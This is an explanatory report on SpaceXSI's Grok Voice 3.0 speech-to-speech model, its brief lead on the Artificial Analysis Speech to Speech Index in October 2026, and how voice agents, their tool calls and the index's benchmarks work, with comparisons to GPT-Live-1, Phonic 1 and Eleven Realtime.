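# Grok Voice 3.0 and the Artificial Analysis Speech to Speech Index

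## What was released in October 2026, and by whom

Grok Voice 3.0 is an AI model that listens to speech and replies in speech. SpaceXSI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX, released it on 14 October 2026 and sells it mainly to businesses that want to automate customer support and sales calls. That day, the company announced that the model had taken first place on the Speech to Speech Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, with a score of 86.9. A model called Phonic 1 took the lead on 29 October with a score of 87.1.

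Businesses use the model through SpaceXSI's Voice Agent API (application programming interface), which connects their software to it. A developer writes instructions for the agent, picks a voice, connects the model to a phone line or an app, and pays eight cents a minute. Consumers mostly use Grok Voice in other companies' products. It is used most in Tesla cars, where drivers check calendars and answer email with it, according to *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index* (Riley, 2026), a report for the technology news site SiliconANGLE. It also answers the phone at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business.

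### The company and its three names

SpaceXSI began as xAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 on undisclosed terms (Fortune, 2026). In May, Musk said that xAI would stop operating as a separate company and become SpaceX's AI business under the name SpaceXAI (ProPakistani, *Elon Musk's xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*). The company made that name official in early July with a post on X (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, Engadget).

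The third name, SpaceXSI, followed three months later and originated in a speech by US President Donald Trump. In September he told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super", so that AI became "super intelligence". On 4 October a user on X asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Musk answered that the company would make the change. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) noted that he gave no timetable. The Grok Voice 3.0 announcement carried the new name on 14 October.

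The product's history appears under three company names, all of which refer to the same business. The voice announcements of December 2025 and April 2026 come from xAI, and the company's website is still at xAI's old address.

The ownership also affects how much weight to give the company's accounts of its own success, because the two best-known users of Grok Voice have ties to the company. Starlink is a sister business that belongs to SpaceX, and Tesla shares a chief executive, Musk, with SpaceX. Their use of the model shows that it works at scale on real calls, but is weaker evidence that a buyer without such ties would have chosen it over a competitor's model.

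### A support call, and the terms for its parts

A Starlink customer might call because their internet has been down for two days. They describe the problem, read out an account number, correct a digit halfway through, and ask for money back. The software has to understand the caller over a phone line, find the account, check for an outage, work out whether the company's rules allow a credit, issue the credit, and tell the caller about it, all without long silences.

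One way to build such software is to chain three products together, which engineers call a cascaded system. Speech recognition turns the caller's audio into text, a text language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech model, which Artificial Analysis calls a "native audio model", takes audio in and produces audio out without separate products for these steps.

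A transcript omits the caller's tone of voice, so "it's been down for two days" looks the same whether the caller is resigned or furious. A model that works on the audio can pick up the difference and answer in a suitable tone. LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* credits the single-model design with this ability and with shorter delays. LiveKit supplies software for real-time audio and had just become xAI's partner, so it had a reason to praise the design, but the argument is a standard one. SpaceXSI offers products for both designs. Its *Voice Overview* lists a transcription service and a text-to-speech service alongside Grok Voice, and a developer could build a cascaded system by putting a text model between those two services.

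A voice agent is a speech system that can carry out tasks during a conversation as well as talk. For example, it can credit a Starlink customer's account rather than only explain the company's refund policy.

It does so through a tool call, a structured request by which a model looks something up or acts in another system. For the credit, the request might contain the name of the action, the account number and the amount. The developer decides in advance which tools the model can use. According to *Speech to Speech*, SpaceXSI's technical documentation for the product, the developer gives each custom tool a name, a plain-language description and a list of the values it needs. Ready-made tools search the web, posts on X or a company's own uploaded documents. The model writes the request, other software carries it out and sends back the result, and the model uses that result in its next sentence.

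Starlink's agent had 28 tools by the spring of 2026, according to xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026), the announcement of an earlier model in the series. It guided customers through hardware troubleshooting, sent out replacement equipment and granted service credits without an employee approving each step. Mistakes in this work cost money, and an agent that credits the wrong account has failed the call, however warm and fluent it sounds. Several of the tests of these models therefore check the tool calls, or the state of the customer database afterwards, as well as the conversation.

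The last term is full duplex, which means able to listen and speak at the same time. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania, Barres and colleagues, 2026) defines full-duplex voice agents this way and describes them as moving quickly from research into commercial use. In the Starlink call, the agent needs this ability when it reads the account number back and the caller breaks in to correct it. A system that couldn't listen while speaking would talk over the correction and miss it. A full-duplex agent also has to tell interruptions from sounds like "mm-hmm", because an agent that stops at every sound is nearly as tiresome for callers as one that never stops.

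### Artificial Analysis, its index and the competing models

Artificial Analysis compares AI models, and the companies that run them, on quality, speed and price. Riley calls it an independent testing firm, and SpaceXSI describes the results as independent. The firm launched its speech index on 23 June 2026 in a post that ranked OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 first and xAI's model second (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

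The index now averages scores on four measures: spoken reasoning questions, simulated customer service calls, the preferences of people who speak with two systems without knowing which they are, and the share of those conversations in which the system completed the task. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* restricts the index to speech-to-speech models with valid results on all four. By mid-November, 22 entries on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had index scores, ranging from 54.4 to 87.1. Some models have more than one entry because the firm tests them at several settings.

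Three competitors matter most for the October result.

- GPT-Live-1, from OpenAI, scored 83.2. Its voice model conducts the conversation and hands the reasoning and the tool calls to a second model behind it, in this case GPT-6 Astra.
- Gemini 3.8 Live, from Google, scored 82.6 in a version with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at greater length. The standard version scored 74.5.
- Phonic 1, the model that took first place from Grok Voice 3.0, scored 87.1 at its "High" setting, a margin of 0.2 points.

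GPT-Live-1 does not fit the definition of a speech-to-speech model neatly, because it divides the work between two models. Artificial Analysis still ranks it with the other speech-to-speech models and not with cascaded systems, which the company tests only in its blind calls with people.

SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) reports the index score of 86.9 and makes two larger claims: that the model is the most intelligent speech-to-speech model in the world, and that it "sets a new record for resolving customer support calls". Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard confirms the score. The model ranked first in mid-October, so "most intelligent" was a fair description at the time if one accepts the index as a measure of intelligence.

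Whether Grok Voice 3.0's claim of a record on support calls holds depends on the test. On τ-Voice, the simulated customer service calls that count towards the index, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 scored 71.6%. On EVA-Bench, a separate test of business voice agents from the software company ServiceNow, Grok Voice 3.0 had the highest accuracy, 74%. It also had the highest task success rate of the models that SpaceXSI compared in the blind calls with people. SpaceXSI's first comparison table gives the index, three of its four components and one test from outside the index, but omits τ-Voice, the component on which GPT-Live-1 beat Grok Voice 3.0.

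### The product line and its double names

Grok Voice 3.0 is the latest model in a line that began on 17 December 2025, when xAI gave outside developers access to the technology that already ran voice conversations in its apps and in Tesla cars. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025) stressed that the company had built the whole system itself, including the component that detects when someone is speaking. The announcement did not name the underlying model. It was probably the one that the documentation later called grok-voice-fast-1.0, the older model with which xAI compared its next one in April 2026.

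xAI released the next model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, on 23 April 2026. The name referred to its main new feature, reasoning in the background during a conversation, which xAI said did not slow its replies. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 followed on 29 July.

xAI then dropped "Think Fast" from its model names and renamed the models it had already released. The July announcement is now titled *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0*, and its text calls the April model Grok Voice 1.0. Artificial Analysis gave Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 a score of 75.7% in June, and the retitled page lists the same score for "Grok Voice 1.0".

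| Release | Name at release | Current name | Index score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Grok Voice Agent API (model unnamed) | Probably Grok Voice Fast 1.0 | None |
| 23 April 2026 | Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | Grok Voice 1.0 | 73.7 |
| 29 July 2026 | Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | Grok Voice 2.0 | 81.3 |
| 14 October 2026 | Grok Voice 3.0 | Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 |

Grok Voice Fast 1.0 is a separate model from Grok Voice 1.0. It is older and much weaker, scoring 27.4% on τ-Voice compared with 52.1% for Grok Voice 1.0. Index scores from before the end of August are based on a different set of tests from the current one, which is why Grok Voice 2.0 has 82.9% on the company's July page but 81.3 on the current leaderboard.

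Version 3.0 scored 5.6 points higher than version 2.0 on the current scale. Version 2.0 trailed both GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live, so the October release moved SpaceXSI ahead of its two large competitors.

### The automatic upgrade

Many of SpaceXSI's customers did not have to do anything to get the new model. A developer who connects to Grok Voice must specify either a fixed version, such as grok-voice-2.0, or the alias grok-voice-latest, which the company can point at whichever version it considers current. In the last week of July, the documentation described this alias as standing for the newest voice model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's technical pages.

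Customers had a week's warning before the summer upgrade. The 29 July log entry, also from Tech Dev Notes, records the arrival of Think Fast 2.0 and the alias's planned switch to it on 5 August. In October, the alias had already switched when Riley reported on the release that same day. SpaceXSI kept the connection, settings and price unchanged, so an agent that used the alias kept working without new code.

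This convenience is risky for a business whose agent can issue refunds. Two versions of a model can respond differently to the same instructions, and a higher average score doesn't guarantee that a particular company's calls will go better. A support team that had tuned its instructions to version 2.0 through the alias had version 3.0 answering its customers on 14 October, whether or not anyone there had tried it first. A developer can avoid such surprises by naming a fixed version, but SpaceXSI has marked version 2.0 as deprecated, meaning that it still works but is being phased out, and tells its users to move to 3.0.

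## How Grok Voice handles a call, from sound to action

Suppose a Starlink customer phones support because their satellite dish has gone offline. A single agent running on Grok Voice 3.0 can handle such a call from the identity check to the replacement equipment, according to *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews that relays SpaceXSI's announcement. The call is invented, but its steps come from SpaceXSI's developer documentation, which the company updated the day after it released the model.

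### The audio connection

During a call, a WebSocket connects the business's software to SpaceXSI's servers. This is an internet connection that stays open so that both sides can send data at any time. The first messages set the agent's instructions, voice and tools, and the audio format. The software then sends the caller's speech in short pieces, ideally about a tenth of a second each, and receives the agent's speech in pieces too.

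Digital audio consists of samples, which are measurements of the sound wave. Grok Voice uses 24,000 two-byte samples a second by default, so a tenth of a second of audio takes up 4,800 bytes. Ordinary phone lines carry only 8,000 samples a second, a rate Grok Voice also accepts. Audio at that rate can't contain frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. A spoken serial number is therefore harder for any model to make out over the phone than through an app.

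If the WebSocket connection also drops during a call, the conversation history disappears by default, so an agent that had just credited the customer's account could reconnect with no record of the credit and issue a second one. A developer can prevent this by turning on session resumption, which stores the conversation on the server and replays it on reconnection, unless the session has been inactive for more than 30 minutes. The replay includes transcripts, tool calls and their results, but not the original audio, so the customer's tone of voice is lost.

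Many support calls open with a fixed notice, such as "This call is being recorded." Grok Voice can speak the notice word for word without involving the model, and the developer can prevent callers from interrupting it. In that case, the server discards the caller's audio until the notice ends, so a customer who starts explaining the problem too early will have to start again.

### Deciding that the caller has finished

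Next, the system determines when to answer. Voice activity detection identifies when someone is speaking in the audio stream. With the automatic setting, SpaceXSI's servers run this detection and determine when the caller has finished. A developer can instead have their own software mark the end of each turn, which suits an app with a push-to-talk button but not a phone call.

The hard part is telling whether a speaker has finished or only paused. Our customer might read half a serial number off the dish, stop to wipe the label, and carry on. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that older voice models relied on silence to detect the end of a turn, so they could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end and interrupt. Waiting longer before each reply reduces these mistakes but slows the conversation.

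SpaceXSI documents no Grok Voice session setting for how long a pause must last. The company's separate transcription service has a feature called Smart Turn that detects the end of a turn, but SpaceXSI does not connect it to Grok Voice on the page that lists it.

An optional timer makes the agent speak after a set period of silence and restarts after each response. If the agent asks the customer to check a cable outside and nobody speaks for two minutes, a ten-second timer could make the agent check on them eight or nine times before they return.

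### Getting the words right

A speech-to-speech model works from audio, but it still needs to recognise words accurately because those words end up in tool calls. *Tool calling in voice agents*, published by Soniox, which sells speech recognition, points out that the dates, quantities and account numbers in a tool call are subject to every difficulty of recognising spoken letters and digits. One wrong digit in an account number could lead the agent to troubleshoot another customer's dish.

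Developers can reduce such errors by giving Grok Voice a list of up to 100 key terms, such as product names, and a hint about the caller's language. Reading information back to the caller also helps. In an xAI demonstration in April, Grok Voice 1.0 took down an address that the speaker corrected while giving it, looked up the corrected version, and read the result back for confirmation.

The most specific evidence on how well Grok Voice recognizes speech comes from xAI's own test of version 2.0, which used thousands of short phrases in 24 languages. The test measured word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words actually spoken. xAI reported a 1.5- to 2-fold improvement over two dedicated transcription models, Deepgram's Nova 3 and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, and a 1.4-fold improvement over Grok Voice 1.0. If a dedicated model made six errors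 per hundred words, Grok Voice 2.0 would make three or four. In noisy settings, xAI reported an advantage of about tenfold over dedicated models.

The claimed lead is large, but xAI ran the test itself and chose both the phrases and the competitors. Short phrases don't show how well a model follows a customer who rambles and changes their mind. An average across 24 languages can hide poor results in one of them, and word error rate counts a missed "the" the same as a wrong digit in an account number. The tenfold figure needs the most caution, because xAI had worked specifically on noise and phone-line compression, and the result depends heavily on which noise it chose. The July results are also for version 2.0, so they can't establish whether version 3.0 kept the gains, though it may well have.

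SpaceXSI's running transcript of the caller comes from grok-transcribe, a transcription model that the developer has to select. If the voice model works directly from the audio, its interpretation may differ from the transcript. A developer investigating a failed call could then find the right serial number in the log even though the agent looked up the wrong one.

### Reasoning while speaking

Once the customer has explained the problem, the model has to choose whether to ask another question, give advice or call a tool. Language models often make better choices if they first work through the problem in reasoning tokens, small units of text that the user doesn't hear. But on a phone call, the customer has to wait in silence if the model reasons before it speaks.

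xAI described a way round this in July: Grok Voice models reason while they speak. The agent might begin with "Let me pull up your account and check for outages", which takes about four seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The model can use those seconds to work out which lookups it needs.

The amount of reasoning still matters because a tool call has to wait for the reasoning behind it. At the median, version 2.0 used about 40% as many reasoning tokens per response as version 1.0. The median describes a typical reply, though, and the difficult calls that most need reasoning may be quite different. xAI reported that in live use, tool calls usually ran before the agent had finished its first sentence.

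The agent starts its first sentence before the model has finished reasoning, so that sentence can turn out to be wrong. xAI did not discuss this drawback. If the agent opens with "I can credit you for that" and the rules turn out to forbid a credit, it has to retract the offer or break the rules. Neutral openings are safer, but they can annoy callers. OpenAI's *realtime models prompting*, a guide for developers using its voice models, warns that badly used holding phrases become filler and make the wait feel longer.

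### The tool call

For the offline dish, the agent may need to look up the account, check the area for an outage and test the equipment. The model picks the tools based on the conversation so far and the agent's instructions, and writes a request for each.

Where a tool runs depends on its type. SpaceXSI's servers run web and document searches. They also call tools on outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The business's own software runs custom functions, such as issuing a credit, and sends back the result. The business can therefore check each request first, for example by refusing any credit above a set amount, and doesn't have to rely on the model to follow its instructions.

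The model can request several custom functions at once. The business's software can run them at the same time, but it must return all the results before prompting the model to continue. SpaceXSI warns that otherwise the model responds without the complete context. The agent could then tell the customer to restart the dish when the missing result would have shown that the whole area was offline.

Replies can also overlap. When the model speaks and calls a tool in the same response, the server sends all the audio first and then the tool request. The server can produce speech faster than it plays, so the tool request can arrive while the caller is still listening to that audio. This probably explains how version 2.0's tool calls could run so early. But if the business's software requests the next reply immediately, the two replies play over each other. SpaceXSI recommends running the tool at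 once, sending back the result, and waiting until the first reply has nearly finished playing before requesting the next. The early tool call shortens the silence after the first reply, but the caller still has to listen to that reply.

Tools also fail for ordinary reasons, such as an account system not responding. The agent then needs to say something, because silence on a phone line sounds like a dropped call.

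### The reply and the interruption

The agent now tells the customer that there is no outage and starts explaining how to restart the dish. The audio arrives in pieces, and the business's software should play each one immediately instead of waiting for the full reply. If the agent mispronounces a product name, the developer can supply a replacement spelling that changes the pronunciation but not the transcript.

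Halfway through the explanation, the customer interrupts to say, "I've already done that." Automatic turn detection lets the caller do this while the agent is speaking. Over a plain WebSocket, the business's software must also discard any speech it hasn't yet played, which may be several seconds' worth. Otherwise, the agent keeps talking about restarting the dish.

False interruptions are a problem too. *One Pepper, Every Door* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a voice assistant called Pepper that kept cutting itself off on an iPhone's speaker. Its first two answers stopped after about 25 milliseconds, although nobody had spoken. A common cause is echo, where the microphone picks up the agent's own voice and the software treats it as the caller's. The same thing can happen to a support agent whenever a customer puts the phone on speaker.

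An interruption during a tool call is more serious. If the customer says "don't send a new dish" just after the request has gone out, stopping the agent's speech does not cancel the order. The business's software has to cancel it separately or ask for confirmation before placing any order.

### What SpaceXSI has disclosed about the design

The documentation for version 3.0 describes the connection, turn detection and tool calls in detail but gives much less information about the model itself. The reasoning setting is "high" by default, and the only documented alternative is "none". These settings don't show whether the model reasons before or during its speech. Claims about that timing come from announcements of earlier versions, as does the claim that the company trained the main components itself.

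| Design detail | Version and date of the claim |
|---|---|
| In-house training of the voice activity detection, the audio models and the tokenizer, which breaks data into units a model can process | First API model, December 2025 |
| Reasoning in the background with no added delay | Version 1.0, April 2026 |
| Reasoning during speech, as a feature of Grok Voice models generally | Version 2.0 announcement, July 2026 |
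| About 0.4 times the reasoning tokens of version 1.0, with most tool calls running before the first sentence ends | Version 2.0, July 2026 |
| Same connection, settings and events as version 2.0, with reasoning on by default | Version 3.0, October 2026 |

Version 3.0 probably still reasons while it speaks, since xAI presented this as a feature of the whole line. Version 2.0's figures are less likely to apply exactly, because a company can make a model more accurate by letting it reason longer.

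Training the components in-house lets the company fix problems without waiting for a supplier. If callers complain that the agent cuts them off, for example, the company can retrain the component responsible. In-house training does not mean that the components are better than a supplier's.

SpaceXSI has not disclosed the model's size, training data or architecture, and the term "speech-to-speech" leaves unclear how the system produces its replies. LiveKit described the first Grok voice API as a single model that takes in and produces speech. But SpaceXSI's documentation for version 3.0 says the pronunciation feature swaps words in the model's output "before text-to-speech", so the reply exists as text before it becomes sound. The same model might then voice that text, or a separate component might. A separate component could match a worried caller's mood only if it received some information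 about that mood along with the words.

OpenAI is similarly secretive. It has not disclosed parameter counts (a measure of a model's size), architecture details or training data for its GPT-Live models, according to *One model talks another one thinks*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI.

### GPT-Live-1: one model talks while another reasons

OpenAI has at least explained how it divides the work. GPT-Live-1 is full duplex, so it doesn't have to wait for the caller's turn to end. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. In early tests by Speak, which makes a language tutor, GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems did, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Support calls may improve by less, because OpenAI chose which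 customer to feature and people pause a lot when using a language tutor.

The developer chooses the second model, which does the harder reasoning and the tool calls. In the offline dish example, the voice model could keep talking with the customer about the router's lights while GPT-6 Astra checks the account and works through the troubleshooting rules. This resembles Grok Voice's reasoning during speech, which xAI called unique to its models three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-Live in ChatGPT. However, Grok Voice, as xAI describes it, does not need a second model.

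The split mainly gives businesses flexibility. They can use a cheap model for appointment changes and a stronger one for billing disputes, and they can switch to a better reasoning model without changing the voice.

The handover between the two models is the weak point. The second model works from text, so it misses a caller's hesitation unless the voice model or the developer's software describes it. The conversation also continues while the second model works. If the customer mentions that the dish is at a different address, the new address has to reach the second model before it orders a replacement. In OpenAI's sample code, the developer's application passes the context to the second model and returns the answer, which gives developers more control but also more code to get right.

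### Phonic 1: tools that run before the caller has finished

Phonic 1 starts tools even earlier. Phonic's *The speech-to-speech model company* advertises it as the only speech-to-speech model that can call tools while the caller is still speaking. As soon as a customer gives an account number, the agent can look up the account, and the result may be ready before the customer has finished describing the problem. Phonic says this puts an end to "let me check on that". Like OpenAI, Phonic also uses other models, which it calls supervisor agents, to help with reasoning and tool calls. A newer version, Phonic 1.1, now leads the index with 89.1, according to Artificial Analysis' leaderboard.

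An earlier paper, *Shanks* (2025), describes a method that lets a spoken language model reason while it listens. In travel-planning conversations that used tools from Booking.com, the model completed 56.9% of its tool calls before the user finished speaking. Without the method, it could not make any tool calls until the user had finished.

Speaking takes several seconds, so starting lookups early can save a lot of waiting. But people change their minds mid-sentence. If a customer says "Send me a new dish, or actually, let me try another cable first," an agent that acts too early could order the shipment halfway through. Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user's turn is confirmed* describes this risk in the company's own voice agents, which begin preparing a reply before confirming that the user has finished. An agent could end a call or book an appointment while the user is still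 completing the sentence. Deepgram added a setting that holds back chosen tools until the turn is over and discards the request if the user keeps talking.

Phonic's early tool calls are also optional. In LiveKit's software for connecting to Phonic, they are off by default, and the developer turns them on for each tool separately. A developer building a Starlink agent would sensibly allow early account lookups, which do no harm if they prove unnecessary, but not early credits or shipments. The time Phonic's feature saves therefore depends on how much of a call consists of lookups.

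### Eleven Realtime: a cascade sold as one model

ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic voices, took the opposite approach. It released Eleven Realtime on 20 October and calls it a speech-to-speech model, although it is a cascaded system whose parts ElevenLabs has tuned to work together. Kim (2026), in *Introducing Eleven Realtime*, argues that the name fits because customers send audio, get audio back and connect to a single model. That describes the product fairly, but readers can learn little about a system's design from the label.

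A cascade has the advantage of producing text at every step. If the agent troubleshoots the wrong dish, the business can check whether the system misheard the serial number or heard it correctly and chose the wrong action. Software can also remove personal details from the text, or check a reply against company rules before the customer hears it. Grok Voice's transcripts allow some of this, but they may not match what the model worked from. A business that has to explain a mistaken refund may value having text from each step more than a natural-sounding voice.

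ElevenLabs appears to have overcome the usual delay of a cascade. In results that Kim attributes to Artificial Analysis, both versions start speaking in about 0.6 seconds, slightly sooner than Grok Voice 3.0. These times don't measure whether the system notices that a customer is upset.

The cheaper version, Eleven Realtime v1 Mini, is also worse at using tools. It completed 60.3% of the tasks that required them, compared with 87.1% for v1 Max, and ElevenLabs recommends Max for agents that rely heavily on tool calls. The two versions scored almost the same when people rated their conversations, 988 for Mini and 998 for Max, so a business that compared them only by listening to conversations could easily choose Mini despite its weaker tool use.

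## Scripted tests of spoken reasoning and turn-taking

In two of its tests, Artificial Analysis plays fixed recordings to a model and checks its response. Big Bench Audio consists of spoken logic puzzles. Full Duplex Bench tests conversational timing, such as whether the model waits while a speaker pauses. Big Bench Audio counts towards the index, and Full Duplex Bench did until August 2026. Every model gets the same recordings, which makes the scores easy to compare. But a recording can't react to what the model says, so neither test shows how a whole call would go.

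These scores come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in mid-November:

| Model | Big Bench Audio | Errors in 1,000 questions | Full Duplex Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 97.1% | 29 | 77.8% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 97.2% | 28 | 95.1% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 15 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 97.7% | 23 | 91.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | 90.1% | 99 | 94.9% |
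| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 99.7% | 3 | 98.9% |

### Big Bench Audio

Artificial Analysis released Big Bench Audio in December 2024 to test whether models reason worse in speech than in text. The firm took 1,000 questions from Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult text questions for language models, and turned them into audio with 23 synthetic voices. It then compared transcripts of the recordings with the original wording and checked doubtful cases by hand.

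The questions come in four kinds, with 250 of each:

- **Formal fallacies.** The model decides whether a conclusion follows from the premises. For example, if all of Glenna's close friends are also Tamara's, and everyone outside two named groups is Glenna's close friend, then everyone outside those groups is Tamara's close friend.
- **Navigation.** The model decides whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. Someone who walks ten steps, turns around, and walks four steps and then six has returned.
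- **Object counting.** The model adds up the items of one type in a list, such as the fruits.
- **Web of lies.** The model works out whether the last person in a chain of accusations tells the truth.

In one web-of-lies question, the model has to say whether Gwenn tells the truth. Leda tells the truth, and Alexis says that Leda lies, so Alexis is lying. Sal says that Alexis lies, so Sal is truthful. Phoebe says that Sal tells the truth, and Gwenn says that Phoebe does, so both are truthful and the answer is yes. Each step is easy, but a single mistake reverses the final answer.

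The model answers aloud. Software transcribes the model's answer, and a second language model compares the transcript with the official answer and marks the reply correct or incorrect. The tone and pace of the reply don't affect the mark.

In early results from Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly in text, but its speech-to-speech version got only 66% right. When the questions arrived as text and the model answered aloud, it scored 74%, so both listening and speaking made it less accurate. A cascaded system built around GPT-4o was almost as accurate as text alone, which gave businesses that cared about correct answers good reason to choose a cascade at the time.

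That gap has mostly closed. Grok Voice 3.0 got 15 questions wrong, Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking got 23 wrong, and GPT-Live-1 got 99 wrong. The eight-question difference between Grok Voice and Gemini could be luck, and another 1,000 similar questions could easily reverse their order. GPT-Live-1 is too far behind the other two for luck to explain the difference.

GPT-Live-1's puzzle errors probably start in the voice model that conducts the conversation. It scored almost the same, 89.0%, with a different reasoning model, Sol, although that switch cut its score on τ-Voice's simulated service calls from 74.5% to 59.3%. If the reasoning model caused most of the puzzle errors, changing it should have made more difference. The voice model may mishear some questions, or answer them itself instead of passing them to the reasoning model.

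### A test near its ceiling

At least six models had beaten Grok Voice 3.0 on Big Bench Audio by late November. Ant Group's Ming-3.0-audio-flash led with 99.8%, or two errors, according to Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese version of its leaderboard. StepAudio 3 Realtime, from the Chinese company StepFun, made three errors. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, Phonic 1, Eleven Realtime v1 Max and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime scored between 98.7% and 99.2%.

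The top models make so few errors on Big Bench Audio that a handful of badly worded questions or marking mistakes could change their order. The test still separates weak models from good ones but can hardly rank the good ones. It also barely reflects Grok Voice's progress on harder work. Between versions 1.0 and 3.0, Grok Voice's Big Bench Audio score rose by 1.4 points, while its τ-Voice score rose by 19.5.

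Anyone can download the questions and official answers, so some may have ended up in models' training data. There is no evidence that this happened with Grok Voice, but the possibility is another reason to give little weight to the last percentage point.

### What the puzzles have to do with a support call

Support agents need some of this reasoning. Suppose a company gives credits for outages longer than a day, except to customers who have already received a credit that month. An agent that confuses the rule with its exception will credit the wrong customers. A model that fails simple logic puzzles would be a poor choice for this job.

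Each Big Bench Audio puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but a customer with an offline dish may not mention that they moved house last week, and the agent has to notice that something is missing and ask. The test also involves no tool calls or company policies, and it doesn't penalize slow replies, such as those of StepAudio 3 Realtime, which take nearly nine seconds to start.

The marking is also lenient about names. Under the instructions published in 2024, the judge accepts "Lida" for "Leda". This is sensible in a logic test, but a support agent that made the same mistake could open another customer's account.

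Puzzle results can be a poor predictor of how well a model handles service calls. GPT-Live-1 made more than six times as many puzzle errors as Grok Voice 3.0 but completed more of the simulated calls.

### The scoring changes of March and May 2026

Scores from before the spring of 2026 are hard to compare with current ones because Artificial Analysis changed the marking twice. Until March, the firm ignored questions that a model failed to answer, so a model that answered 900 questions and got 855 right would have scored 95%. Since March, the firm has divided the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, 1,000, which would give the same model 85.5%. It also replaced the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

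In May, the firm updated the judge and the marking software again so that they would more reliably find the correct final answer in a long response. Under the 2024 instructions, the judge marked the first answer if a response contradicted itself, so a model that talked through a wrong option before reaching the right one could lose the mark.

The March change lowered the scores of models that often failed to answer, and the May change probably raised those of long-winded ones. A score from 2025 could therefore differ from a current one even if the model has not changed. The current rule also explains how Moshi, an open model from the French lab Kyutai, can score 4.4%. Three of the four question types have only two possible answers, so guessing should earn about 37%, and Moshi must often have given no usable answer.

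### Full Duplex Bench

Artificial Analysis built its timing test from parts of two academic benchmarks by overlapping research teams. The recordings for pauses and turn-taking come from *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025), and those for interruptions and backchannels come from its extension, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025). A backchannel is a short sound or word, such as "mm-hmm", that a listener uses to show attention without asking to speak.

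The actual recordings are not support calls, but the offline dish illustrates what each measure checks:

| Measure | What the caller does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause handling | Reads half a serial number and stops to wipe the label | The agent stays silent | The agent says, "Thanks, I'll look that up" |
| Turn-taking | Asks, "What should I do now?" and waits | The agent answers | The agent says nothing |
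| Interruptions | Cuts into the instructions to ask for a refund instead | The agent discusses the refund | The agent carries on with the instructions |
| Backchannels | Says "mm-hmm" during the instructions | The agent carries on | The agent stops and treats "mm-hmm" as a new request |

To test how models handle pauses, Lin, Lian and colleagues used 216 clips from Candor, an 850-hour collection of recorded conversations, and 137 clips they made with synthetic speech. Each Candor clip contains a pause of 0.4 to 1.0 seconds in the middle of a speaker's turn. The researchers picked turns of at least five seconds without overlapping speech, then reviewed them by hand. A model fails if it says anything more than a backchannel, which they define as a single word lasting less than a second.

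The 119 turn-taking clips also come from Candor. In these, the original speakers replied to each other within 0.4 seconds. The researchers added five seconds of silence to the end of each clip to give the model time to respond.

The second paper supplied 200 interruptions and 99 backchannels, all in synthetic speech. Each one plays while the model is talking and uses the same voice as the user's first question. GPT-4o then classifies a transcript of the model's next words as either responding to the new remark or continuing the earlier answer.

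The measures are useful together because a crude strategy that passes one will fail another. A model that never speaks handles every pause perfectly but misses every turn. A model that stops at the slightest sound handles interruptions well but backchannels badly.

The 2025 results show such trade-offs. Moshi took its turn in 94% of the turn-taking clips, but it broke into 98% of the pauses in the real recordings. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime handled 78% of interruptions and kept talking after 70% of backchannels. Amazon's Nova Sonic kept talking after 98% of backchannels, but it talked through most interruptions and handled only 24%.

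### The timing scores

Grok Voice improved most between April and July 2026, from 77.8% for version 1.0 to 95.1% for version 2.0. Version 3.0 added only 1.9 points, which put it fourth among the 37 models with a score. Phonic 1 had no Full Duplex Bench score.

Grok Voice 3.0's lead of 2.1 points over GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra depends on the reasoning model. With Sol instead, GPT-Live-1 scored 97.3%, slightly more than Grok Voice. The voice model handles the timing in both cases, so changing the reasoning model should hardly affect turn-taking, yet it shifted the score by 2.4 points. Google's standard Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1%, 4.2 points more than the version with extended thinking.

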